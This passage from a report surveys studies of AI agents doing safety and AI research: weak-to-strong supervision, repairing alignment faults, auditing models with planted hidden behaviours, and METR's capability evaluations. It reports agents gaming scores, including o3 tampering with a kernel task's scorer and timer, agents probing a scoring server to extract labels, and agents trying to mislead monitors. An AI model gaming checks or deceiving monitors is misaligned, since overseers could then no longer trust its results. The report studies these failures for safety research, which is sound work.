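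Leading 26 percent of the work also does not translate directly into speed. If those tasks now took people no time and the other 74 percent took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast by the bottleneck formula. For a fourfold gain, the bottom of Cotra's first range, the work that Claude does not lead would also have to go about three times as fast, which seems within reach if Claude is collaborating on most of it. For researchers to be ten times as productive, as Cotra estimates, that work would have to go 7.4 times as fast. This is far beyond anything METR has measured in its controlled studies, although none of them compares working with the newest models to working without AI.

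## Agents doing alignment research: experiments on safety tasks

METR's assessment of Anthropic mostly concerns research that makes models more capable. Since 2025, several teams have tested agents on safety research. The agents have done well when researchers already had the right answers or a good benchmark. There is much less evidence about how agents do when researchers have neither.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

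In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with a weaker model's labels. If AI systems become much more capable than people, human supervisors may face a larger version of this problem and will sometimes reward bad work because they can't tell it is bad. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used a small open model in place of the human supervisors and one about eight times as large in place of the more capable system.

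The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies is better. The small model labeled thousands of pairs and got many wrong. A large model that imitated these labels would repeat the mistakes. But a large model has often learned enough from its earlier training to judge better than the small one, and a good training method brings out that ability.

The score is the performance gap recovered:

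performance gap recovered = (result − weak teacher) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the weak teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the ceiling is 80 percent, a new method that gets the strong model to 75 percent has recovered (75 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60), or 75 percent, of the gap. A score of 0 means the strong model is no better than its teacher.

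Calculating this score requires the correct labels, which Wen and colleagues had but withheld from the agents. With a system more capable than people, nobody would have the correct labels for the hardest cases, so nobody could measure how much of the gap a method had recovered. People would have to trust the method based on its results on easier problems.

### Nine agents and two researchers

For the human baseline, two of the study's authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a best score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97. The agents could post findings to a shared forum, copy one another's code and submit predictions to a server that returned a score. The run cost about $18,000 in language model use and computing.

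One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.93, uses the fact that a sound judgment between two replies should not depend on their order. It searches the strong model's internal activity for a pattern that gives consistent answers when the replies swap places. It gives more weight to training examples where this pattern agrees with the weak teacher, then adjusts the strong model until its answers are confident and consistent.

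The comparison favours the agents in several ways. The two people tuned existing methods, while the agents started with working versions of those methods and could invent new ones. The agents could also check their scores as often as they liked, so the final 0.97 partly reflects choosing whatever happened to do well on that test. They also had more time. If the people worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' total. The costs are closer, because 112 hours at $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in a later study, come to $16,800, not counting computing. These advantages don't seem enough to explain the gap between 0.23 and 0.97, but the experiment doesn't show what two experts would achieve with the same freedom and a larger budget.

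People also contributed to the agents' result by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas, as agents did in ResearchGym, and reached only about three times the human score, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). More detailed instructions did not help. Agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing did worse than agents that could run a small experiment first and then decide what to do.

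### Whether the methods carried over

A method tuned to one dataset may work only because it exploits that dataset's peculiarities. Wen and colleagues therefore applied two of the agents' methods to new tasks, judging answers to maths problems and computer code. They allowed changes to the settings but not the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on maths but reduced performance on code, because it depended on the strong model's untrained guesses, which are much less accurate for code.

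These results are better evidence than the 0.97 because the agents had not used the new tasks to develop their methods. They also show how much a method can depend on what the model already knows.

Anthropic tried one of the agents' methods in production, using its own training systems on Claude Sonnet 4, but the model improved by only half a percentage point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. They tried only one simple way of asking the model for its preferences, and its answers were too uncertain to correct the teacher's mistakes. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the best method would work on a large commercial model.

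### Cheating that nobody predicted

Wen and colleagues had tried to make the tasks hard to cheat on. The agents still found several ways to do it:

- On maths, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and chose that answer.
- On code, agents ran the programs against tests to see which ones worked. They also worked out which model had probably written each program and which models made fewer mistakes.
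- Some trained the same method with many random starting points, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one.
- Some extracted correct labels from the scoring server. They changed one prediction, left the rest alone and checked whether the score rose.

The last trick works because each question has only two possible answers. With 1,000 test questions and a gap of 20 percentage points, one more right answer raises the score by 0.005, which is enough to reveal the label. Limiting the number of submissions stopped this only when the limit was about ten for the whole run.

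Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught, so the cheating does not invalidate the main result. But none of the researchers had predicted any of these tricks, and catching them would have been harder if the researchers had not had the right answers to the tasks.

### Repairing ten known faults

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. These included deception, flattering users by agreeing with their false beliefs, and leaking private information. Each behaviour already had several public benchmarks.

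The score is like performance gap recovered, except that the gap runs from the original model's result to a perfect one. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of their scores across three to five benchmarks, which is lower when improvement is uneven. For example, closing 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 percent on a third gives an ordinary average of 63 percent but a geometric mean of 43 percent.

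This experiment had stronger safeguards than the earlier one. Agents never saw the test questions, and they had to write a short paper describing each method before learning its result, so they could not invent a justification afterwards. A monitoring model read the code before it ran. A method failed if it clearly damaged the tested model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. Those checks might not catch a model that had started refusing harmless questions, the side effect studied in the refusal project. The team added a check for this in later runs on larger models.

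The best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents were not told about. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly still worked when tested with Petri, a tool in which one language model tests another over several turns of conversation. When agents trained against only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

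Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had written papers on the faults and had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents' best method closed 85 percent of the gap, while the average human proposal closed 20 percent. Against the best human proposal, the agents' lead was only 20 percent.

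The researchers could not run their ideas and improve them, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero, partly because any method that damages the model's other abilities scores zero. A researcher who saw a zero would normally adjust the method and try again. Chen and colleagues accept that this is not a direct comparison. The experiment does show that agents can search through many methods for only about $4 an hour in language model use.

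Agents that started from a researcher's idea scored no differently from agents that chose their own direction, in a comparison of 30 runs of each kind. But every run began with a review of published research, so both groups had plenty of human ideas to work from. Most of their methods refined well-known ones. On the flattery task, 98 percent of the proposals used the same published technique.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of them, the agent reran an unchanged method and hoped for a better score, as agents did in InnovationEval. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten attempts the agent built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor (some attempts involved more than one of these). The monitor ran on the same model as the agents, so it could have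 missed the kinds of cheating that model is bad at recognising, and the true rate may be higher.

### A weaker model trains a stronger one

In another test, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, before most of Anthropic's alignment training had been applied. In 60 hours the agent tried more than 50 sets of training examples. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score across the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, after full training, had closed 72 percent.

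This is more encouraging than the failed attempt with Sonnet 4, but the two percentages are hard to compare. The agent was trying to raise its score on Petri, and Petri also produced the final figures. Anthropic calculates that the agent's solution was about 15,000 times as efficient as the company's own procedure. However, the company's training has to deal with far more than these ten faults, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvement would survive the long reinforcement learning that commercial models go through.

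Both this test and the main experiment depend on someone having recognised a fault and built a way to measure it. The agents have no score to raise if nobody has noticed the fault, or if it is so rare that tests seldom trigger it.

### Looking for planted flaws

An alignment audit searches a model for unknown faults. To test auditors, researchers plant a flaw in a model and see whether the auditors find it. In one such test, Anthropic taught a model about errors in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. Four teams of people investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, as described in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

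In July 2025 Anthropic introduced three auditing agents and gave one of them the same model:

| Agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Find the hidden objective in the model that people had audited | Solved in 13% of attempts alone, 42% when another agent combined many agents' findings |
| Evaluation builder | Write a test for a behaviour that researchers name | 88% of runs could tell models with the behaviour from models without it |
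| Red-teaming agent | Search for any worrying behaviour | Found 7 of 10 planted behaviours |

The investigator often fixed on an early hypothesis, so running many copies helped. If four independent agents each had a 13 percent chance of success, at least one would find the answer 43 percent of the time (1 − 0.87^4). Repetition could therefore explain much of the improvement to 42 percent, but the right finding still had to be identified without an answer key. Three of the four human teams succeeded, a much higher rate, though four teams are a small sample. Anthropic had also developed the investigator on the same model used in the test, which may have raised its score.

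The red-teaming agent leaves more work to people, because someone has to read the many suspicious conversations it produces. It has also found behaviour that nobody planted, though. When Anthropic assessed its Claude 4 models, the agent found several of the tendencies that the company later described publicly.

AuditBench tests auditing on a larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, hostility to AI regulation and a quiet preference for Russia's interests, in copies of an open model. Combining two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to admit to it produced 56 models. An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigated each one and could then make ten guesses at the planted behaviour.

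When the agent could only converse with the model under investigation, it found the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58 percent. With this tool, another model writes many unfinished texts, and the agent sees how the investigated model completes them. When agents had to write the texts themselves, in two thirds of runs they never used the tool.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the flaw. On models that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it, the best tool succeeded more than 80 percent of the time. On the most resistant models, which had learned from example conversations and been penalised for confessing, the average success rate across tools was 22 percent. On these models, no tool beat plain conversation by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which kind of planted flaw most resembles flaws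 that arise by accident, so neither figure predicts how often an agent would catch those.

AuditBench has no human baseline, and stronger agents would probably do better than Haiku 4.5. In its tests, agents found the planted behaviour 30.9 percent of the time when they could read conversations from Petri, run with its default instructions, and 35.5 percent of the time when they couldn't. Agents with the conversations tended to follow up whatever Petri had flagged and neglect their own ideas. A good Petri score is therefore weak evidence about faults that its instructions don't cover.

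An agent working with a person can do better on easy cases. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that such a pair correctly identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, and a more dangerous model might well hide it.

### Finding a concept inside a model

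Interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers inside a model represent. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a model's internal activity into a large number of features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or tax documents, and asked them to find the best of 131,072 features for each.

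The agent writes sample texts and sees which features respond. For Portuguese, it might compare a Portuguese sentence with an English sentence about Portugal, to rule out features that respond to the topic and not the language. Tan and colleagues then compare the chosen feature with one that experts had selected, on three measures:

| Measure | Best agent | Expert's feature |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly the feature responds, relative to all others | 75.4 | 100 |
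| How well it separates the concept from similar texts | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| How far boosting it pushes the model's answers towards the concept | 31.5 | 57.8 |
| Overall | 65.8 | 85.6 |

Different agents lead on different measures, but Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has the best overall score, barely ahead of two Claude models. The agents often designed sensible comparisons but misread the measurements.

The large gap on the third measure may be weaker evidence about the agents' skill than it seems. The agents could measure how features responded to text, but their tools didn't let them boost a feature and see what happened, which is what this measure tests. The evaluators also set the strength of the boost differently for the agents' features and the experts'. The experts' column describes a curated collection of good answers, so it doesn't show how well a person would do with the same tools in the same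 time.

Researchers can score this task because they already know the concept and have a good feature for it. An investigation of a new model would often start with strange behaviour and no idea which concept to look for. In an AuditBench example of this difficulty, a model cheated at programming problems by writing in the expected answers. The interpretability tool showed features connected with test inputs and outputs, but the agents still asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

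Answers to some questions can be scored even when nobody knows the right answer beforehand, because an experiment can supply it. Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to kill a frozen program, and an agent suspects that the word "kill" is the reason. The agent can test this by replacing the word with "stop" and asking again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system that finds unexpected behaviour in language models and runs experiments of this kind. They asked agents to predict the outcomes. Agents with tools for reading a model's internal activity did no better than agents that only read the conversation.

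This approach avoids the artificiality of planted flaws, but it only works for behaviour that someone can safely trigger. Researchers can't use it to test what a model would do if it had a real chance to take control of a company's computers.

### Questions without a score

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, supplied the research question about personas in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. They asked how the characters that language models adopt are structured and how well people can control them. The agent had no score to improve, and its paper received 2 out of 6.

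The agent had planned to spend about 42 hours exploring and to compare three methods. After five hours it had tested one, seen some positive results and dropped the other two methods. A later test, which gave a rival method the same amount of training, overturned the paper's main claim. The agent did report one finding that interested the human researchers. Other work had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. The agent found that training on the style of such answers alone did not have this effect.

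Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in either of their case studies. The agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. With only two cases, this may be chance, but it makes sense that agents would cheat less when they have no score to raise. The agents failed at choosing what to test and how thoroughly to test it, which better protection against cheating would not fix.

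Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that questions like this are central to safety research. They distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks, on which experts may disagree. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is also systematically wrong. Deciding whether a new model is safe enough to release involves at least two of these: judging what good test results imply about behaviour in the world, and combining many such results into one overall estimate of risk.

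Combining test results is hard because tests can fail for the same reason. Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous model 10 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, all three will miss it once in a thousand cases. But if they fail in the same cases, such as when the model recognises that it is being tested, all three will miss it one time in ten. An estimate that assumed independence would then be wrong by a factor of a hundred, even if each individual result were correct.

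People make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues think agents' mistakes will be harder to spot, because training rewards agents for work that people approve of, and the errors that remain are the ones people tend to miss. Agents that run on the same model may also share blind spots. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose an error, but in alignment research people might release a dangerous system first. The argument is largely theoretical, but the weak-to-strong experiment gives it some support, since its designers built the task to resist tricks and still foresaw none of the ones the agents used.

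Anthropic hopes that weak-to-strong supervision will help train agents on fuzzy research tasks. If agents find a training method that works across many subjects, developers could use it to train other agents on these tasks, with imperfect human judgments as the weak labels. Bowkis and colleagues also see this kind of generalisation as one of the two main ways forward, but point out that nobody can directly check whether it has worked, because the final task has no reliable score. The drop from 0.94 on maths to 0.47 on code shows how poorly a method can generalise even between two tasks with reliable scores.

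*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes running experiments, making a particular model behave better, and conceptual research, which includes working out what to aim for and how to measure it. Experiments are the most obvious fit for current agents. The weak-to-strong agents ran experiments, and the agents in the ten-fault study also improved particular models, but in both studies people did the conceptual work of choosing the problem and the measure. Anthropic expects the main bottleneck to move from proposing ideas to designing good evaluations. Its 2025 agent already wrote a valid test in 88 percent of runs, after researchers told it which behaviour to look for.

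## Where agents stall across these studies

The studies so far differ in their tasks, models and human comparisons. The table below orders them roughly by how quickly an agent finds out whether its work is good, starting with studies where it can get a score on demand and ending with those where it gets no score. The last row is separate because it covers a whole company's progress.

| Study | Feedback during the work | Human baseline | Agents' latest standing |
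|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | A score on demand for six of seven tasks | 61 experts, eight hours per attempt | Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds in 97% of attempts |
| Weak-to-strong supervision | A score from a server | Two researchers tuning older methods for seven days | 0.97, against 0.23 for the people |
| Ten alignment faults | A benchmark score for each method | Ideas from 28 researchers, who could not refine them | Agents ahead on all seven faults compared |
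| METR's time horizons | Clear goals and automatic scoring at the end | Paid experts, with estimated times for many long tasks | Even odds on tasks of about a working week |
| MLE-bench | No score, but agents can test themselves on data they set aside | Old leaderboards, with unknown working times | Medals in 61% of attempts, without known leaks |
| PaperBench and PAPERBENCHX | The paper's results to aim for | For PaperBench, eight people with or working towards a PhD | On PAPERBENCHX, 59% of marks and 13 full reproductions in 93 tasks |
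| InnovationEval | Slow, noisy training runs | A published method, with no timed people | No agent matched the method |
| OpenAI researchers' own tasks | Varies | Estimated working times | 46% success without help on tasks of 2 to 4 hours, 35% on 4 to 8 hours |
| Case studies by Kirgis and colleagues | No score | Researchers who had studied the same questions | 2 and 1 out of 6 |
| METR's judgment tasks | No score | Ratings by METR staff, and people's performance at scoring arguments | Borderline at designing evaluations, below people at scoring arguments |
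| METR's assessment of Anthropic | Benchmark scores of new models | The company's own earlier pace | Progress about twice as fast, but Anthropic redacted most of the informative evidence |

Agents match or beat the available human baseline near the top of the table and fall short near the bottom. Feedback is probably not the only reason, because the people in the lower rows are also harder to beat. A Kaggle entrant may be a beginner, while the graders in the case studies had spent months on the question. But agents can do well on topics that are difficult for people. Weak-to-strong supervision is an open research problem, and agents did very well on it once Wen and colleagues had defined a score for it.

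### Giving up too early, or on the wrong thing

Early agents ran out of useful things to do. On PaperBench, o1 made most of its progress in the first hour, and on RE-Bench people overtook the agents at longer time budgets. MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, suggests that current agents can keep up a long piece of work. In its tasks, agents recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the source code. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), current agents can complete such tasks even when the work would take people weeks.

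Progress on this kind of job is easy to check. An agent can run the original program and its own copy on the same input and compare the outputs, and each mismatch shows what to fix next. A failed research experiment is much less informative, because the fault could lie in the idea, the code or the settings. On RE-Bench, agents held on to assumptions that the evidence contradicted, but in InnovationEval, Fable 5.1 dropped SDPO, a method that works, after several bad runs. Both mistakes could come from misjudging how much a result proves.

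Suppose an agent thinks a new method has an even chance of working. A method that doesn't work always fails the test, and one that does work still fails 60 percent of the time because of bugs or bad settings. After one failed run, the chance that the method works is

0.5 × 0.6 ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 37.5 percent.

An invented example shows why an experienced researcher checks the code before believing a negative result. A new method has a 50 percent chance of working, but bugs make working methods fail 60 percent of the time, and methods that don't work always fail. After one failed run, the chance that the method works is still about 38 percent, but an agent that forgets about bugs would give up. After three failures with unrelated causes, the chance is still 18 percent, which may be worth another try if the method would be valuable. If the agent first checks its code on a problem with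 a known answer, and so cuts the failure rate of working methods to 10 percent, a single failed run lowers the chance to 9 percent, and dropping the method is reasonable.

Newer agents stop early less often when they have a score to improve, as Hambardzumyan and colleagues' 72-hour Kaggle runs showed. The problem remains when they have no score, as in the case studies, where agents running on Opus 4.8 gave up their most ambitious aims early and left much of their budget unused.

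### Success half the time and four times in five

In METR's original study, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. METR reports that the two have since followed very similar trends, so newer models have lengthened both without closing the gap.

Even if the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons stays constant, reliability on a given task can improve quickly. A ratio of four to six is 2 to 2.6 doublings, so with a doubling time of 3.6 months, the best agents would reach an 80% success rate on a task seven to nine months after they first reached 50%. The delay may be longer for the newest models, because gains on very hard tasks lengthen the 50% horizon first. With a ratio of ten, it would be a year. The 80% horizon can also change little from one release to the next. By tdo's figures, GPT-5 raised the best 80% horizon from 20 minutes to 25.

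Unreliability does more harm when tasks depend on one another. Suppose a project has ten tasks, each at the agent's 80% horizon, and a mistake in any of them ruins the rest. The agent has a 0.8^10, or 11%, chance of completing all ten alone. If it notices and repairs half of its own failures, its success rate on each task rises to 90% and its chance of completing the project rises to 35%. If it repaired none, a person who caught every failure would step in twice on average. That is modest work for someone who is watching, and the need for it helps explain why so many of the longer successful tasks at OpenAI involved an intervention.

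### Cheating on the score

Quick feedback helps agents, but they can also cheat the program that provides it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes OpenAI's o3 doing this on Optimize a Kernel, the RE-Bench task of computing running totals on a graphics chip. The scoring program calculates the correct totals, runs the agent's program, compares the answers and measures the time. In one run, o3 wrote a program that found the totals the scoring program had already calculated and returned them. It also switched off the step that makes the timer wait for the chip to finish. As a result, the scoring program recorded a correct answer in almost no time.

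METR found reward hacking in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on the HCAST tasks and at least 30 percent of its runs on RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, o3 tried to cheat at some point in every run. METR suspects the rate was higher on RE-Bench because the model could read the whole scoring function, though the tasks were also harder and the scaffold was different.

METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the kernel exploit followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time, so misunderstanding does not explain the exploit. Telling the model not to cheat made almost no difference on Optimize LLM Foundry. o3 still planned a hack in 14 of 20 attempts when the prompt presented that task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. METR paid its human experts for high scores, but it knows of only one who did anything comparable. People had simpler ways to cheat, such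 as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

METR's staff found the cheating on RE-Bench by inspecting runs with implausibly high scores, then every run on the tasks where they had found a hack. Cheating doesn't stand out in HCAST scores, which can't go above 1, so METR had another language model read those runs and flag suspicious ones for people to check.

METR compared the two methods on RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both found the same two cases. The language model found two more and the score check found one more, for five in total. Ecologists estimate an animal population from two separate surveys by multiplying the two counts and dividing by the number of animals seen in both. Here that gives 4 × 3 ÷ 2 = 6, so about one case would have escaped both methods. This estimate rests on very few cases and assumes that each method misses different ones. A hack that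 raised the score only slightly and looked like ordinary code could escape both, so the true number may well be higher.

Some cases are hard to classify even after someone finds them. On the Rust contest task, agents often wrote code to read answers they wrongly believed were on the computer, and METR still counted this as reward hacking. On Restricted Architecture MLM, agents used forbidden operations, but METR left the task out of its count because the agents might have forgotten the rule. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, found that an AI judge was highly effective when the cheating was unambiguous, and that adding hidden tests improved detection very little.

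### Successes that did not survive review

METR now flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review the flagged runs before settling the score. The review makes a large difference on tasks that take people eight hours or more. Agents cheated in at least 16 percent of successful runs on these tasks, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of METR's risk assessment of four AI companies.

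Suppose an agent seems to succeed in 60 percent of its runs on eight-hour tasks. If METR rejects 16 percent of those successes, the success rate falls to about 50 percent, so the agent's 50% horizon is eight hours. If METR had accepted all of them, a curve with a slope of 0.6 would have put the horizon at almost 13 hours. Undetected cheating in the same share of successes would inflate the result just as much.

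Newer models still reward hack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June 2026, cheated so often that METR could not settle on an estimate of its time horizon. In one task it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests, much as Anthropic's weak-to-strong agents had extracted labels from their scoring server. METR cautions that a scaffold's prompts can also affect how often a model cheats, so they may explain part of the difference between models.

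A fall in detected cheating would not necessarily be good news either. An AI review of GPT-5's reasoning caught many cases, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), but such a review depends on the model reasoning openly about what it is doing. METR warns that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating also rewards any cheating the monitor misses. The misleading write-ups in InnovationEval were already harder to catch than the kernel exploit because they contained few outright falsehoods.

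### Choosing what to measure

An agent can also fail by honestly pursuing a poor goal. When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, the model solved some that no public model had solved before, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

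One of METR's open-ended tasks is to work out how to mimic sunlight. An agent might decide to measure brightness, improve it greatly and report success, even though its lamp still lacked many of the colours in sunlight. The engineering could be correct and the measurements could be accurate, so someone would have to ask what the light was for to notice that brightness was the wrong measure.

Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 update included tasks that depend heavily on such judgments. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR researchers then rated. A designer has to choose an ability or danger worth measuring, invent a task that reveals it and anticipate ways a model could pass without having the ability. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. But the same report describes newer models such as Claude Opus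 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

Both statements can be true if a design can meet METR's standard without being useful. A design might be coherent and feasible but measure something that existing tests already cover. In that case, the models have progressed from poor designs to passable ones but have not yet produced one that METR would want to use. The result would mean more with a human comparison, which Newsroom America does not include. METR's staff presumably reject many of their own ideas too, and a few dozen proposals from outside researchers might also have contained nothing they wanted.

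Anthropic's evaluation-building agent did much better in 2025, but it did not have to decide which behaviour was worth testing for.

In METR's other judgment task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The arguments probably come from Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a dataset of rated arguments on conceptual questions that METR (2026) also used in its September tests of Claude Opus 5.5. Raters have to judge more than logic, because a valid argument can rest on an implausible premise or answer an objection that nobody would raise. No experiment can settle how good an argument is, so the standard has to be human judgment. The task is therefore a fair test of whether models have caught up with human raters, but a poor test of whether they have surpassed them, because a model with better judgment would lose marks wherever it disagreed with the raters.

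### What newer models have fixed

Failures that an agent can detect itself, such as crashes, have declined the most. For example, agents replicating papers no longer seem to lose most of their marks between writing the code and running it.

Agents' code has also become more usable, though usability is harder to check automatically. In METR's 2025 study of 18 tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on about seven, and reviewers found none of the code ready to use. By March 2026, maintainers would have rejected only about half of the test-passing code that recent agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, according to METR's *Notes*. At that rejection rate, the chance of all seven earlier solutions being rejected would have been less than 1 percent (0.5^7), so bad luck alone is unlikely to explain the older result. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the tasks and reviewers were different.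 Scoring by tests alone would still count about twice as many successes as the maintainers would.

### Why judgment lags

Agents may do poorly on judgment tasks because of how companies train their models. Reinforcement learning requires a quick way to recognise success. A program can grade thousands of attempts at a coding problem in an hour, but it may take a year to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and even then a success may have been luck. If this is the main reason, judgment will keep falling behind until someone finds a good way to reward it.

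Epoch AI's study of whether AI progress has accelerated offers some support for this explanation. The three measures that sped up are mostly about programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. The one that did not, WeirdML V2, tests models without external tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. However, Epoch AI has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change of pace. METR's recent tests of individual models also fit. METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

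Ease of checking can't fully explain where agents succeed and fail, though. METR found that models' time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that required operating a computer by looking at the screen than on software tasks. A program can often check that kind of work too, and METR attributes the difference partly to poor perception.

Another explanation is that agents' judgment is improving along with their other skills but started further behind. The change from "clearly below" to "borderline" in a year fits this explanation, and so does the improvement in usable code. In METR's original study, agents improved about as fast on messy tasks as on clean ones, though a program could score even the messy ones.

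The two explanations lead to different predictions about the gap. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon on METR's tasks is about 18 times the 2.2-hour horizon on researchers' own tasks, calculated earlier from OpenAI's success rates. If both horizons double every 3.6 months, the gap will stay at 18-fold, and agents will take about 15 months to reach the same horizon on researchers' tasks that they have on METR's today. But if the horizon on researchers' tasks doubles only every five months, as OpenAI's rates from March to October suggest, the gap will grow to about 34-fold within a year.

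OpenAI's rates are therefore weak evidence that the gap is widening. They cover only seven months, during which delegation was changing, and the tasks differ in many ways besides how much judgment they need.

The choice of benchmarks may also exaggerate the gap. METR acknowledges that, like most benchmark developers, it mainly writes tasks that models cannot yet do but may manage within one or two years. Developers have little reason to build a benchmark for work on which they expect no progress, so published trends come mostly from areas where they expected fast improvement. An ability that improves at an ordinary pace will look slow compared with those trends.

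Both explanations are probably partly right, with training on checkable tasks improving judgment indirectly and more slowly. A company could test this by giving one copy of a model much more reinforcement learning on code and mathematics, then having experts rate both copies' research plans without knowing which copy wrote them. If the extra training improved the code but not the plans, judgment would need separate training.

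Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the November update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. A rating such as "borderline above the bar" has no units, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from it, and every new data point takes time from experts who could otherwise be designing evaluations.

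## When agents could do useful empirical safety research

An agent is useful to a safety team if the team gets more reliable results with it than without it, after counting the time people spend writing instructions, checking the work and repairing mistakes. The agent doesn't have to match a researcher to meet this standard. Much empirical safety research suits this kind of help. For example, Anthropic gave its agents known alignment faults to repair, partly because researchers' time was limiting progress on them. Repairing a fault involves proposing a fix, running the experiment and checking that the fix holds in new situations without damaging the model's other abilities.

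The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a much higher bar in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*. His milestone is AI that can safely do alignment research at the level of top human experts. An agent could save a team time years before it reached that level, so two people who agree about what agents can do can still give very different dates for "automated safety research".

### What a success rate is worth

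Suppose a safety researcher could do a task in three hours but gives it to an agent. If the agent fails, the researcher notices and does the whole task by hand. On average,

time saved = success rate × human time − time spent specifying and checking

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of tasks of about this length without help, so the first term is 0.46 × 180, or 83 minutes. The researcher saves about 33 minutes per task if writing the instructions and checking the result take 50 minutes, but loses about 17 if they take 100. With March's success rate of 23 percent, the researcher would have lost about 9 minutes per task even if they took only 50.

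Delegating longer tasks can save more time even though agents fail at them more often. At October's 35 percent success rate for tasks of four to eight hours, an agent saves an average of 126 minutes on a six-hour task, before subtracting the time the researcher spends specifying the task and checking the result. If specifying and checking still take 50 minutes, the researcher saves 76 minutes. If they take 100 minutes because the task is twice as long, the researcher saves only 26. A researcher can often check a faster training script in a few minutes, however long it took to write, but a longer analysis usually takes longer to check.

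The formula treats a task that succeeds after a small correction as a complete failure, which undervalues agents. If another 20 percent of the three-hour tasks succeed after a 20-minute correction, the researcher saves an average of 32 more minutes per task.

### Mistakes nobody notices

The calculation so far assumes that the researcher catches every failure. Suppose instead that the researcher misses one failure in ten. The agent fails on 54 percent of tasks, so the researcher accepts a wrong result on 5.4 percent of them, which is about a tenth of the results they accept. If a project depends on ten accepted results, the chance that all ten are right is about one in three.

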